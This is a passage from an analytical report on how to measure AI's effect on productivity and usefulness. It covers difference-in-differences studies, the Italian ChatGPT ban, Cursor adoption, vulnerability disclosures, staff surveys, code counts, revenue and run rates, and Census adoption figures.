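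The method assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that without the tool the first team would also have gained 3 reports. Nobody can observe this directly, but analysts can check whether the two teams moved together in earlier periods. If the first team was already gaining 2 more reports per period than the second, about half of the estimated effect would probably have happened anyway. Passing this check supports the assumption but doesn't prove it, because noisy data can hide a difference in trends, and the check can't detect something that starts at the same time as the tool, such as a new manager.

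Trends can be parallel in absolute numbers but not in percentages, or the reverse. The second team improved by 19%. If the first team had improved by the same percentage without the tool, it would have reached 23.75 reports, and the tool's effect would be only 3.25 reports. The analyst should choose between numbers and percentages before seeing the results.

A release that reaches everyone on the same day leaves no comparison group. When one team gets a new AI tool before another, and the second team already has an older tool, comparing the teams measures what the new tool adds over the older one.

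### When the comparison group already has the tool

Companies often give a new tool to one group after another. Suppose two groups each produce 100 units a month, and the tool adds 10 units in the first month of use and 30 in the second, as people learn.

| Month | Early group | Late group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 110 (gets the tool) | 100 |
| 3 | 130 | 110 (gets the tool) |

The traditional regression gives each group and each month its own baseline. With these numbers, it averages two comparisons. Between months 1 and 2, the early group gains 10 units more than the late group, a correct estimate of the tool's effect. Between months 2 and 3, the late group gains 10 while the early group gains 20, so the tool appears to reduce output by 10. The two estimates average to zero, although the tool raised output in every month anyone used it, by an average of nearly 17 units.

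The second comparison fails because the early group is still improving with the tool. If the effect had stayed at 10 units, both comparisons would have given the right answer. This problem is likely to be common with AI, since users learn and developers keep improving the tools. Newer methods estimate the baseline only from people who don't yet have the tool. In the example, they would need a third group that never gets the tool, because everyone in the first two groups has it by month 3. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used one of these methods to study AI-assisted programming.

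### A gradual rollout to support agents

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large business-software company. The company introduced an AI tool, mostly in autumn 2020 and the following winter, that suggested replies during text chats. Agents first needed a three-hour training session, and only two people ran the sessions, so members of the same team got access at different times.

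Agents with the tool resolved 2.5 problems an hour, 47% more than the 1.7 resolved by agents who never got it. But the agents who got the tool had been resolving 2.0 an hour before they had it. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared agents with their own earlier results, adjusting for the month and for time in the job, they estimated a smaller gain of 0.30 problems an hour, or 15%. The gain appeared in the first month, grew slightly in the second and then held steady. The traditional regression is least prone to bias when an effect follows this pattern, and several newer methods produced similar estimates.

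Managers chose which agents to train, so they may have picked those who were about to improve anyway. To check this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues predicted each agent's access from the date when the first person on the same team got the tool. This raised the estimate to 0.55 problems an hour, so the evidence for a gain is stronger than the evidence that it was exactly 15%. The least skilled fifth of agents improved by 36%, while the most skilled had no significant gain in productivity and a slight fall in quality.

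The tool used GPT-3, an OpenAI model that came out before ChatGPT, so these numbers are weak evidence about current AI. A later study of customer service at Alibaba, *Generative AI in Action* (2026), found that AI can improve interactions with customers without resolving more of their problems, and that it disrupted the best agents' work.

The support agents also seem to have learned from the tool. When it broke down, agents who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, though the data from these breakdowns are noisy. If people keep some of what they learned, taking AI away will cause a smaller loss than the original gain.

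### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 31 March 2023 over privacy concerns, and service returned about four weeks later. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) argues that a sudden loss gives cleaner evidence than gradual adoption, because nobody chooses when it happens and it affects everyone at once. *Beyond Code* and *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) both used public activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, but reached different conclusions.

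| | Kreitmeir and Raschky's comparison | Bonabi and colleagues' comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Countries compared with Italy | Austria, France and Spain | France and Portugal |
| Period | Four working days before the ban and four after | Eight weeks before, the four-week ban, and four weeks after |
| Measure of output | Whether a programmer was productive on a given day | Combined activity in starting projects, adding code and proposing changes |
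| Overall result | No clear change | 6.4% fall during the ban |
| Less experienced programmers | Output rose by about 8% | Output fell the most |

The shorter study's margin of error for overall output runs from a fall of about 4% to a rise of about 9%. That excludes a 6.4% fall on its own measure, so imprecise data alone doesn't explain the disagreement. The measures also differ, because someone who writes less code each day but still writes some would lower the second measure but not the first. Four days is also very little time to observe software projects, which can take weeks to go from design to testing.

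Kreitmeir and Raschky ran two placebo tests, pretending first that the ban had started a week earlier and then that it had happened before Easter 2022. Neither test reproduced the pattern they found in 2023, which makes an ordinary seasonal difference between the countries a less likely explanation. But an earlier version of their work, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), used a smaller sample of professional programmers and reported that output fell by around 50% for two business days before recovering. This one event has produced estimates of −50%, −6.4% and roughly zero, so a forecaster shouldn't rely on any single figure.

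All of these estimates are averages that include people who never used ChatGPT. If a fifth of Italian programmers used it, a 6.4% fall overall would mean a 32% fall for those users. Some users got round the ban with virtual private networks, and programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes code. The estimates therefore measure the effect of losing one early chatbot while other AI was still in use.

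### Open-source projects that chose Cursor

A study by He and colleagues examined 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, the AI code editor that most developers used in METR's first trial. They dated each project's adoption by the first Cursor settings file in its public history. For comparison, they chose 1,380 projects with similar activity over the previous six months and no sign of having adopted Cursor. The data run from January 2024 to August 2025.

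| Outcome | Average change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code added per month | 29% more |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) per month | No clear change |
| Warnings from an automatic code checker | 30% more |
| Code complexity | 42% more |

The average does not show that the burst of activity was short. Projects added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but the gain had disappeared after two months. The extra warnings and complexity remained, partly because there was more code to check. After adjusting for the size of the code and the pace of work, He and colleagues still found 9% more complexity than in comparable projects. They caution that the complexity measure was designed for human-written code.

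More complex code can slow later work, but the researchers estimate that complexity would have had to increase about threefold to cancel Cursor's benefit. They therefore think that many developers also became frustrated and stopped using it. In months when developers edited the Cursor settings, the gain in speed continued. This is weak support for their explanation, because editing the settings requires a commit, so the test only includes months when someone was working on the project.

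The initial burst might also have occurred because developers installed Cursor when starting a big new feature, in which case the extra code would have appeared in the first month even if Cursor did nothing. The projects passed the test for parallel trends, but that test can't detect work that starts with adoption. The lasting increase in complexity is somewhat better evidence of an effect, especially as it was larger in projects where Cursor users did most of the work.

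This study comes closest to testing a particular ingredient, because many of the comparison projects probably used older AI tools. Cursor released its agent features in November 2024 and made them the default in February 2025. The main results were similar for projects that adopted Cursor before and after these changes. This is evidence against agents having been the missing ingredient at that time, but only slight evidence, because projects that adopted in September 2024 could use the agent features two months later. The data also end before the coding agents of winter 2025–26.

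### A jump in disclosed software vulnerabilities

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find security vulnerabilities in software by itself. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) counted about 1,500 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 major organizations in June, over 3.5 times the highest monthly total before the announcement. In a later update, Epoch AI (2026) put June at about 1,550 and July at about 2,500. Revisions to older records also raised the previous maximum from 440 to 490, so June's total was now just over 3 times that maximum and July's was about 5 times.

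A jump this large is unlikely to be ordinary variation, and its timing fits Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), in which Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities by 22 May. But several factors could have increased disclosures together, and testing each one requires different data.

| Possible cause | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| People searched harder | Results from older and newer models on the same code, with the same budget |
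| Companies released a backlog | The date when someone found each vulnerability |
| Reporting or severity ratings changed | New ratings for a random sample from before and after, by reviewers who don't know the dates |
| Recent code contained more faults | The date when someone wrote each faulty piece of code |

More searching almost certainly contributed, since OpenAI started a similar programme and Epoch AI notes that interest in finding bugs may have grown. Firefox results suggest that the model mattered too. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview found over 10,000 serious security flaws*, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview found, compared with 22 from earlier work with Claude Opus 4.6. We don't know how much effort went into each search, so we can't tell how much of this twelvefold difference came from the better model.

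Monthly disclosure totals are hard to interpret because they depend on how fast people can check the AI's findings. Anthropic (2026) reports that its own search of open-source software had produced 37,966 possible vulnerabilities by 2 November. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94% of those, though the reviewed cases may not be typical of the rest. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the software's maintainers. Disclosures could therefore keep rising after the AI has stopped improving, or fall as old vulnerabilities run out, even if the AI remains just as capable.

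This search can't account for most of the jump. It had led to only 230 entries in the public database that Epoch AI used. Even if all of them were serious, came from the 21 organizations and appeared in June, they would make up about a fifth of the rise above the old record. The rest must have come from other sources, including the partners' own searches and other AI models.

Changes in severity ratings are harder to assess. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that outside reviewers did not uphold Mythos's ratings. Such errors would inflate Epoch AI's count only if the published ratings contained similar ones, so an independent check of the published ratings would help.

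A difference-in-differences analysis could also narrow down the causes by comparing the percentage change in disclosures at organizations that got early access with the change at those that got it later. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, Google, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft and NVIDIA among those with early access, and all of them have products in Epoch AI's count. If publicity had made everyone search harder, disclosures should have risen similarly in both groups. A larger rise in the early-access group would point to access to the model as the cause.

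The "before" period in this comparison has to end earlier than the April announcement, because Anthropic's partners already had the model by then. Anthropic also chose partners with especially important software, which may have attracted more searching for vulnerabilities even without the model. An organization without access could still benefit, because Anthropic searches open-source code itself and has found a vulnerability in OpenSSL, another of the 21.

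Even a clear effect on disclosures would leave the gain in usefulness uncertain, because users are safer only once they install a fix. Of the 5,087 vulnerabilities Anthropic had reported by November, maintainers had fixed 629 (12%). A forecast about software security would do better to count installed fixes and allow enough time for users to install them.

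## Self-reported speed-ups and counts of code produced

A trial of a new AI tool takes months, but a company can ask its staff about the tool within days of getting it. Software companies store every change to their code, so counts of output are available almost at once. Both kinds of evidence can cover models that the public can't use yet.

Self-reported speed-ups and code counts are also easy to misread. The developers in METR's 2025 trial believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Code counts don't depend on developers' impressions, but they measure how much code is written rather than how useful it is, and AI makes it easy to write code that nobody needs.

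### Speed and value in METR's survey

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly software engineers, researchers, academics, PhD students, founders and managers. On average, they had been programming for 12 years but using AI agents for only seven months.

METR asked about speed and value separately. For speed, it asked people how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. For value, it asked three questions, including how many months people would have needed, without AI, to produce work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves, all without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The median answer was 3 times for speed, and the medians for the three value questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

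An example adapted from METR shows how the answers can differ so much. Suppose someone spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week on work that AI doesn't speed up, and 4 hours using AI to build a small website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 156 hours, so the speed-up is 3.9 times. But nobody would have spent three weeks on that website, so the gain in value is only what the website is worth, minus the value of what the person would otherwise have done in those 4 hours.

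METR also used the same wording to ask about different years. The median respondent remembered a value gain of 1.3 times in March 2025, reported 2 times for March 2026 and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. A missing-piece forecast depends on the change between two dates, so if people overstate their gains by the same factor every year, the value multiplier still rose by about half between the first two dates. But people may exaggerate more when they are excited about a new feature, which is when a forecaster wants to measure its effect. The 2025 figure also depends on people's memories of a year earlier. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would at least solve the memory problem.

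The sample may not be typical, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and many other respondents came through its staff's professional networks. METR's own employees, who knew about the mistaken beliefs in the 2025 trial, reported the smallest value gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could see public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. It thought only one of the seven clearly had agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though it suspected this person's gain was more in quantity than in value.

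### Anthropic's polls and the meaning of "four times"

Anthropic's polls of its own staff have produced some of the largest self-reported speed-ups. In a 2025 survey, 132 engineers and researchers reported using Claude in 60% of their work and being 50% more productive. That November, a poll of power users gave a median gain of 2 times and a mean of over 3 times, according to a comment quoted in *Wunan's Shortform*. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) puts the median in March 2026 at 4 times.

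The doubling in four months may not mean that something important arrived over the winter, because different people answered the two polls. According to METR, Anthropic surveyed fewer than 20 people for the November model, Claude Opus 4.5, and 130 people on Slack for Claude Mythos Preview. Without the same respondents and the same questions, no one can tell how much of the increase came from the models.

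METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that most of Anthropic's tests of AI autonomy had become too easy for its models, so the company's February 2026 risk report relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to judge whether the models could automate research. METR (2026) considered the results little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and cited its own research on how badly people answer such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters when each person is 6% of the sample. METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low.

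Even an accurate "four times" could mean several things. Ryan Greenblatt distinguishes four of them in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

| Meaning | What "four times" would imply |
|---|---|
| Serial labour acceleration | AI helps the company as much as having every employee do everything four times faster, without AI |
| Parallel labour acceleration | AI helps as much as having four times as many similar employees, without AI |
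| Current work acceleration | Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI |
| Share of work done by AI | AI does three quarters of the work |

The person who built the website has a current work acceleration of 3.9 but a serial acceleration barely above 1. Serial acceleration is worth much more than parallel acceleration, because extra people have to coordinate and some steps can't start until others finish.

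Greenblatt's own guess for Anthropic's serial acceleration is about 1.55 times. If he came to believe it was 4 times, he would expect AI to automate coding in about 1.3 years instead of 4 years, mainly because the models would have to be much more capable than he had thought. He complains that Anthropic published almost nothing about its survey, not even the question. Readers therefore can't tell whether the answer reflects a radical change in AI research or people using AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Staff do use AI for some tasks of this kind. In its 2025 study, Anthropic found that 8.6% of tasks in Claude Code were small fixes that staff said they would normally put off.

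### From code to software that people use

Code counts can show where a gain shrinks between writing code and delivering it to customers. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests written per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, a factor of 2.09.

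That figure includes everything else that changed at the company. He and colleagues' preferred difference-in-differences estimate is lower, at 1.46 times. Output rose by about 12% when people started using AI, and the rest of the gain came as they used it more. The exact size is uncertain, as different methods put the average gain after adoption between 14% and 42%.

The developers don't seem to have gamed the target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so they weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. But each reviewer's load doubled, and the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that got a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

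The company didn't have to undo changes more often, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weaker evidence against slow damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain. He and colleagues caution that none of their checks shows what the extra code was worth. They also caution that their estimates are closer to an upper limit than an average, because the company was keen on AI and paid for unlimited use.

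Other companies may not lose as much human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI projects. The share of pull requests checked by human reviewers was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-assisted pull requests than for others. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, so a few very prolific contributors may have caused most of it.

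*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured the gain at stages closer to the customer, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. It matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, to avoid comparing adopters with people whose AI use was hidden. The table shows the increase 21 to 30 weeks after developers adopted agents that work alongside them.

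| Output | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 741% |
| Files changed | 187% |
| Commits | 109% |
| Pull requests | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 26% |
| Releases of finished software | 20% |

The best-known figures from this study are a 180% increase in commits and a 30% increase in releases. Both add together separate estimates for three generations of tools, starting with the estimate for people who adopted autocomplete in 2022. For a forecaster who wants to know what agents added, the relevant gain in releases is 20%, which excludes autocomplete.

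The percentages are also averages of individual gains, and the least active developers gained most. If one person goes from 1 commit to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but total output rises by only 11%. Some of the increase may come from people adopting tools when they are about to be busy. Developers who adopted Docker, a tool without AI, made 23% more commits in the long run, though Docker itself may have caused some of that increase.

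The gain shrinks again when software reaches the public. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, as did downloads of new Android apps. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than 10 ratings rose from 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether this is because the new apps are worse or because people have limited attention for them. Their data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, where AI could have created a lot of value without any downloads.

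The two studies reach different conclusions about why the gains from agents grow over time. In the study by He and colleagues, output rose as people gained experience, but the researchers couldn't separate this from improvements in the models. When they tested a made-up model release in August 2025, its estimated effect was as large as those of the real releases. Demirer and colleagues think better models are the more likely explanation. Among the first people to adopt Claude Code, the gain was stable for months and then rose sharply when Opus 4.5 came out in November. That timing is suggestive, but their data end in December, only a few weeks after the release.

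### What a rise in code output implies

Suppose that coding takes 5 hours of a 10-hour job and AI makes it ten times faster. The job now takes 5.5 hours, so the whole speeds up only 1.8 times. In general, if coding takes a fraction *f* of the time and becomes *g* times faster, the overall speed-up is:

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *g*)

If *f* is one half, even instant coding can at most double the speed. If people also have to spend an extra hour checking the AI's code, the job takes 6.5 hours and the speed-up falls to 1.5 times.

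Kwa argues that this arithmetic can be too pessimistic. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and coding had taken half the time, code output could at most have doubled, because the other work would have limited it. An eightfold rise means people changed the proportions. If they use their time sensibly, the extra code must be worth something to them.

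To estimate how much, Kwa uses a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas production function. Research output *Y* depends on the quantity of code *C* and of other work *N*:

*Y* = *C*^*β* × *N*^(1 − *β*)

Here *β* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa takes to be a half. If code rises eightfold and other work doesn't change, output rises by a factor of √8, or 2.83. This is an estimate of serial acceleration, the first meaning in Greenblatt's list.

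The result barely changes if code and other work are easier or harder to substitute for each other. Economists measure this ease with the *elasticity of substitution*, which is 1 in the Cobb-Douglas formula and below 1 when the two are complements.

| Elasticity | Required speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
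| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

If code is a strong complement to other work, researchers would want to spend less time coding, so they could have produced eight times as much code only if coding had become extremely fast. That would have freed a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute for other work, they would spend most of their time coding, and a smaller speed-up per hour would be enough to produce the same increase.

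The assumption that old and new code are equally valuable is much less secure. AI often writes more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. If AI made Anthropic's code 1.83 times as long, the real increase would be 4.4 times and the overall gain about 2.1. People also use AI to write code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. If AI's code were 1.5 times as long, and half of what remained after correcting for length were worthless, the real increase would be 2.7 times and the gain 1.6.

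The gain also depends on how much of their time researchers used to spend coding. If it was less than a third, the gain falls below twofold, since the cube root of 8 is 2. But Kwa assumes that AI helps only with code. If it also made other work 1.3 times faster, his main estimate would rise to 3.22. He concludes that the true gain is probably above 2 and perhaps around 2.5, but notes that others at METR disagree.

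Demirer and colleagues found that developers who adopted agents changed 8.4 times as many lines of code, very close to Anthropic's figure. Kwa's formula would convert that to a 2.9-fold gain, but releases rose only 1.2-fold. This doesn't refute Kwa, because releases may have become bigger or better, and open-source developers aren't Anthropic researchers. The results are still a good reason for caution, because they show that lines of code can increase much more than finished work.

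Demirer and colleagues also estimate an elasticity of only 0.25 between AI-assisted code and the human work that follows. This isn't quite the same elasticity as the one in Kwa's model, but if the estimate applied there, Anthropic's coding would have to be about 270 times faster per hour, and researchers would spend under 2% of their time on coding. Neither is plausible, so if bottlenecks are this strong, the more likely explanation is that much of the new code has little value.

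The change from one quarter to the next is more useful for testing a missing-ingredient forecast than the total since 2021. Kwa puts Anthropic's code output per person at 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. His formula converts these to overall gains of 1.6 and 2.4 times, an increase of about half in one quarter. If the AI's code was equally verbose in both quarters, the verbosity cancels out of the comparison. But researchers may stop reading the AI's code as coding gets faster, and the code could then become longer and less useful just as its quantity jumps.

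## Adoption and revenue as measures of usefulness

Revenue from AI services reflects every kind of work that people will pay for, while code counts cover only programming. Customers also only have to decide whether to keep paying, not estimate how much time they save. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls revenue his favourite "benchmark" because it is the hardest to game. He argues that if companies pay more for AI, it is probably doing something more useful for them. Price can differ from value, but he expects the price to be lower than the value because open-source models keep competition fierce.

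Buyers can be wrong about what they'll get, though. A firm that pays for a year of failed experiments adds as much to AI companies' revenue as one that pays the same amount for successful ones. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

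### Users, use and price

Revenue *R* is the number of paying customers *N*, times the amount each one uses *q*, times the price per unit *p*:

*R* = *N* × *q* × *p*

AI companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Use per customer is therefore the number of tasks times the number of tokens per task. Suppose a company's revenue rises by 80% in a quarter:

| Component | Change | Factor |
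|---|---|---|
| Paying customers | 20% more | 1.20 |
| Tasks per customer | 25% more | 1.25 |
| Tokens per task | 60% more | 1.60 |
| Price per token | 25% lower | 0.75 |
| Revenue | 80% more | 1.80 |

Customers completed only 50% more tasks (1.20 × 1.25). The rest of the increase came from longer outputs, partly offset by cheaper tokens.

Any of these components can change without a new capability. Advertising or an employer's mandate can bring in customers. Tokens per task can rise because a model works less efficiently or reasons at length before answering. A reasoning model can therefore increase the bill for a question even if its answer is no better. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* says that customers' agents are completing more steps, that tokens per task are rising, and that both add to Anthropic's revenue.

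Anthropic's share prospectus gives some idea of how much use per customer can grow. According to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), the company's net revenue retention was about 900% in September 2026. By the usual definition, this means customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Anthropic's growth therefore didn't come only from new customers, but the figure doesn't measure how many more tasks existing customers completed. Revenue also depends heavily on a few buyers. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that five customers provided about a quarter of revenue, or 5% each on average. If one customer of that size tripled its spending, Anthropic's revenue would rise by 10%.

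Revenue can understate a gain in usefulness when prices fall. Feedbagel's *Measuring the AI Economy*, a summary of research on AI output in the United States, reports that in 2024 and 2025 spending on AI computing grew by over 140% a year, while output adjusted for quality grew by over 2,000% a year. Spending therefore rose by a factor of about 2.4 each year and output by a factor of about 21, which implies that the price of a given amount of output fell by nearly 90% a year. If competition passes the whole benefit of a new ingredient on to customers, revenue may not change at all.

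A price cut can also create a false jump in revenue. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) describes GPT-6.1 Terra, an OpenAI model that costs half as much as two others in its range. If customers switched from one of those models to Terra and used three times as many tokens, their spending would rise by half, even if Terra could do nothing new. Their spending would halve if they got the same work done with the same number of tokens.

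### Subsidies, shortages and free use

In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion, so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. Some of that spending is for research on future models, so the loss doesn't show how far below cost OpenAI sells its current ones. But investors are covering part of OpenAI's costs, and if they stopped, prices could rise and use could fall without any change in what the models can do.

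A shortage of computing capacity can delay a jump in revenue. Todd reports that the price of computing had historically fallen by about 30% a year, but rose by 30% in four months in early 2026. A company without spare capacity can't meet demand. It may raise prices or limit use, and sell more only when a new data centre opens. An analyst who looked only at sales would then date the capability's arrival to when the data centre opened.

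Revenue also misses most users. PYMNTS puts ChatGPT's paying customers at about 100 million, or 8.5% of its weekly users. Some of the more than one billion people who pay nothing use it for work. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) covers a survey of business owners who had completed a Goldman Sachs training programme. Among those who used AI, 63% used it daily, but 73% used free tools or spent less than $100 a month. OpenAI now shows advertisements in ChatGPT, so its revenue from free users can grow even if the product does nothing new for them.

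### Run rates and unnamed sources

A *run rate* scales recent revenue up to a full year. Willison (2026) quotes a Reuters Breakingviews report, based on an unnamed source, on how Anthropic calculates its run rate. Anthropic reportedly multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and monthly subscription revenue by 12, then adds the two. Under this method, a customer's one-off job costing $100 million adds $1.3 billion to the run rate for four weeks.

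On 29 September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion. But OpenAI gave investors a run rate of about $50 billion that month, according to a Russian article, *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, attributes the lower figure partly to different accounting.

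The quarterly results make it possible to check. OpenAI's revenue had grown by nearly half since the previous quarter. If it grew smoothly at that pace and totalled $10 billion over the quarter, the run rate at the end was:

4 × 10 × ln 1.5 / (1 − 1/1.5) = $49 billion

This fits the lower figure well. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports the same run rate two months later. Comparing the September scoop with the November figure would suggest that OpenAI's sales had fallen by 29%, when they had been flat.

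Companies' revenue figures aren't directly comparable either. Anthropic counts the full value of sales through cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. Suppose a partner keeps $20 of every $100 it sells. A customer who spends $100 through that partner and switches from OpenAI to Anthropic could then add $20 to the two companies' combined revenue without buying any more AI.

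### A false step in the Census Bureau's survey

The US Census Bureau surveys firms every two weeks and asks whether they have recently used AI. According to the Economic Innovation Group, the share that said yes rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025 and 17.3% in November. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports about 18% by the end of the year. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so anyone who had predicted a jump from coding agents might have thought this rise was the one they predicted.

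The Census Bureau had changed the question. According to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the old question covered AI used "in producing goods or services", while the new one, introduced on 17 November, covers AI used "in any business function". A factory that used AI only to write emails should have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. The differences between industries fit this explanation. Allen found that reported use rose by 159% in manufacturing but only 47% in professional services, where office work is the service that firms sell.

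On the old question, the share had risen by 3.9 percentage points in the year to September. Two more months at that pace would have added about 0.65 points, so more than 90% of the 7.3-point rise probably came from the new wording. In *Firms using AI*, Poleg rightly charts the answers to the two questions as separate series.

Answers to the old question had recently suggested the opposite. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* weighted the answers by employment, estimated that AI use had fallen by one percentage point to 11%, and called demand "surprisingly flimsy".

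*Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Tran, 2026) reports that 22% of firms answered yes to the new question by the end of July 2026, up 4 points since the start of the year. That is a rate of 6.9 points a year, well above the old pace of 3.9. In percentage terms, however, growth slowed from 68% to about 41% a year. An analyst could therefore report either an acceleration or a slowdown.

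Other surveys give very different adoption rates, mainly because they count different things. About 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees, so tiny businesses dominate a simple count of firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) shows how much the Census figure rises when firms are weighted by number of employees. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses payments data from Ramp, a corporate card provider.

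| What the figure counts | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI (Census Bureau) | 22% | July 2026 |
| The same survey, weighted by employment | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| US workers using generative AI at work | 41% | November 2025 |
| US workers whose firm uses AI, according to executives | 78% | November 2025 |
| US businesses paying for AI (Ramp) | Over 50% | September 2026 |

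A forecaster who took the "before" figure from one row and the "after" figure from another could find almost any change. The same caution applies to a UK government survey in which the share of businesses using AI rose from 16% in 2025 to 32% in 2026, according to ABC Money's *BCC says wider AI adoption could lift UK GDP more than 10%* (2026). An analyst should compare the two years' questionnaires before concluding that adoption really doubled.

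### A false acceleration in total revenue

Even when definitions stay the same, the growth rate of several companies' total revenue can rise although no single company's growth rate does. Suppose one firm has revenue of 6 that multiplies by 3.5 each year, and another has revenue of 1 that multiplies by 10. Their total revenue multiplies by about 4.4 in the first year and 5.6 in the second, because the faster-growing firm makes up a larger share of the total.

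| Year | Larger firm | Smaller firm | Total | Growth of total | Smaller firm's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 1 | 7 | | 14% |
| 1 | 21 | 10 | 31 | 4.4 times | 32% |
| 2 | 73.5 | 100 | 173.5 | 5.6 times | 58% |
| 3 | 257 | 1,000 | 1,257 | 7.2 times | 80% |

Each year's growth is the average of 3.5 and 10, weighted by the firms' shares at the start of that year, so it rises as the faster-growing firm's share rises.

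Todd describes a similar pattern at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. Their combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of 8-fold in early 2026. He attributes the rising growth rate mostly to the changing mix of companies, since OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold. He leaves open whether Anthropic, once it earns most of the revenue, will slow to OpenAI's pace or keep its own, which would be a true acceleration.

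The mix explains the 2025 figure well, because the example gives growth of 4.4 times and the actual figure was 4.7. It explains much less of the figure for early 2026, because annualized growth in the first quarter of the example's second year is only 5.1 times, compared with the actual 8. Todd also reports that Anthropic's own revenue grew at an annualized 81 times in the first three months of 2026. It tripled in that quarter, while steady tenfold annual growth would have multiplied it by only 1.8. So Anthropic's own growth had accelerated, though the total alone couldn't have shown that.

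The acceleration didn't continue into the third quarter. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) puts Anthropic's growth between the second and third quarters at about 47%, slightly below OpenAI's. Either rate, sustained for a year, would multiply revenue roughly fivefold. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's slowdown to stronger competing models and mentions claims that use is seasonally low in the third quarter. If those claims are right, part of the slowdown was unrelated to AI's capabilities.

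### Value that revenue misses

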